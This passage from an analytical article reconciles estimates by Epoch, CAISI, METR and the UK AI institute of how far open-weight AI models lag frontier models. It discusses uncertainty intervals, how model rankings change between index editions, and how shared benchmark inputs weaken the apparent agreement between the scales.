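Most of the apparent conflict between the eight-month and four-month figures comes from comparing different models. For V4 Pro, Epoch's data give 8.5 months and CAISI gives about eight. For GLM-5.2, Epoch's data give about seven months and CAISI gives about six. The definition also matters, since measuring from the trend line adds 0.8 to 1.8 months.

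Much of the remaining difference comes from what was tested. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking with a model only four months older, although it put GLM-5.2's overall ability six months behind. Four months is at the lower end of the UK institute's range for hacking. Comparing the institute's four months with CAISI's eight means comparing the hacking ability of later models with the general ability of V4 Pro.

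This agreement is less precise than it looks. The 90% interval for V4 Pro's ECI runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which corresponds to a lag of about 5 to 10.5 months. The method is also sensitive to small differences in score, because record scores rise in steps. If the August version of V4 Pro had scored 0.2 points lower, GPT-5.2 Pro would have been the first model to match it, and the lag would have been eight months instead of six.

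If developers of open-weight models tuned them much more heavily to public benchmarks, as Epoch suspects they may, CAISI's private tests should have shown clearly longer lags than Epoch's data. The lags weren't clearly longer for V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, though the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest effect. The firmest disagreement is with the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, which implied a lag of only two months.

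METR's finding about Anthropic also seems to conflict with Epoch's scores only when other developers' models are included. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, while Epoch's record scores have risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. But Epoch's scores for Anthropic's public models alone rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. The overall record rose steadily because OpenAI and Google held it for most of that time while Anthropic was catching up.

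### How much rankings move

Scales can also disagree with their own earlier editions. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues and Epoch's data from September 2026 both score 17 well-known models, from Claude 2 to GPT-5. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.98, but the models span two years. Four of them had been almost tied in the paper, within about six weeks' worth of progress of one another:

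- In 2025 the order was o3-mini, o1, Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
- In 2026 it was Claude Opus 4, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini.

The correlation for these four is −0.4, so the new order partly reverses the old one. Adding a single model can also change the order. When the February forecaster added Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores and refitted the index, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-bench Pro rose. This moved GPT-5.3-Codex's predicted horizon ahead of Opus 4.6's, although neither model had taken any new tests.

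Revising the tasks can change the gaps between models without changing their ranking. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 stayed in the same order. But Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 2.1 to 1.5 times GPT-5's, so a claim that it was twice as good as GPT-5 would no longer have held.

Epoch's September data, which predate GPT-6 Astra, give little basis for ranking neighbouring models among the 20 highest scorers. The 90% intervals overlap in all 19 neighbouring pairs. Scores with overlapping intervals can still differ, but the widest gap, between GPT-5.6 Sol in fourth place and GPT-5.6 Terra in fifth, is 2.2 points. If the errors in their scores are independent, that is slightly less than one standard error, which is far too small to be convincing evidence of a real difference.

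The published intervals therefore do not separate any of the 19 pairs of neighbouring ranks. Claude Fable 5 ranks first, but its interval overlaps those of the next nine models. GPT-5.4, in 11th place, is the first model clearly below it, so the list is better for sorting models into broad groups than for ranking them exactly. Epoch could probably separate some of these models by publishing intervals for the differences between them, because errors that affect several models in the same direction would partly cancel out in a comparison.

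### Shared inputs

Agreement between two scales is weaker evidence when they share data. Epoch's index includes METR's horizons, which are taken directly from METR's analysis according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, so part of the correlation between the two scales is METR's results correlating with themselves. The effect is probably small because the index has dozens of other inputs, but a proper check would first remove METR's results from the index. The index's strong correlations with its own benchmarks (median 0.90) have the same problem, so they confirm very little.

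CAISI and Epoch both use GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and problems from the OTIS mock AIME. They run these tests separately, so agreement between their results is some evidence that neither made a mistake in its setup, but a faulty question or leaked answers would affect both. METR's new index, MCI, will also be weak support for METR's time horizons if the two rely on many of the same runs.

Even scales with no tasks in common can share a bias. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that testers favour clear-cut tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. If so, METR, Epoch and CAISI could agree closely and still all overestimate how useful the models are. Checking for this bias requires a different kind of evidence, such as OpenAI's success rates on its researchers' own requests, but covering several companies' models.
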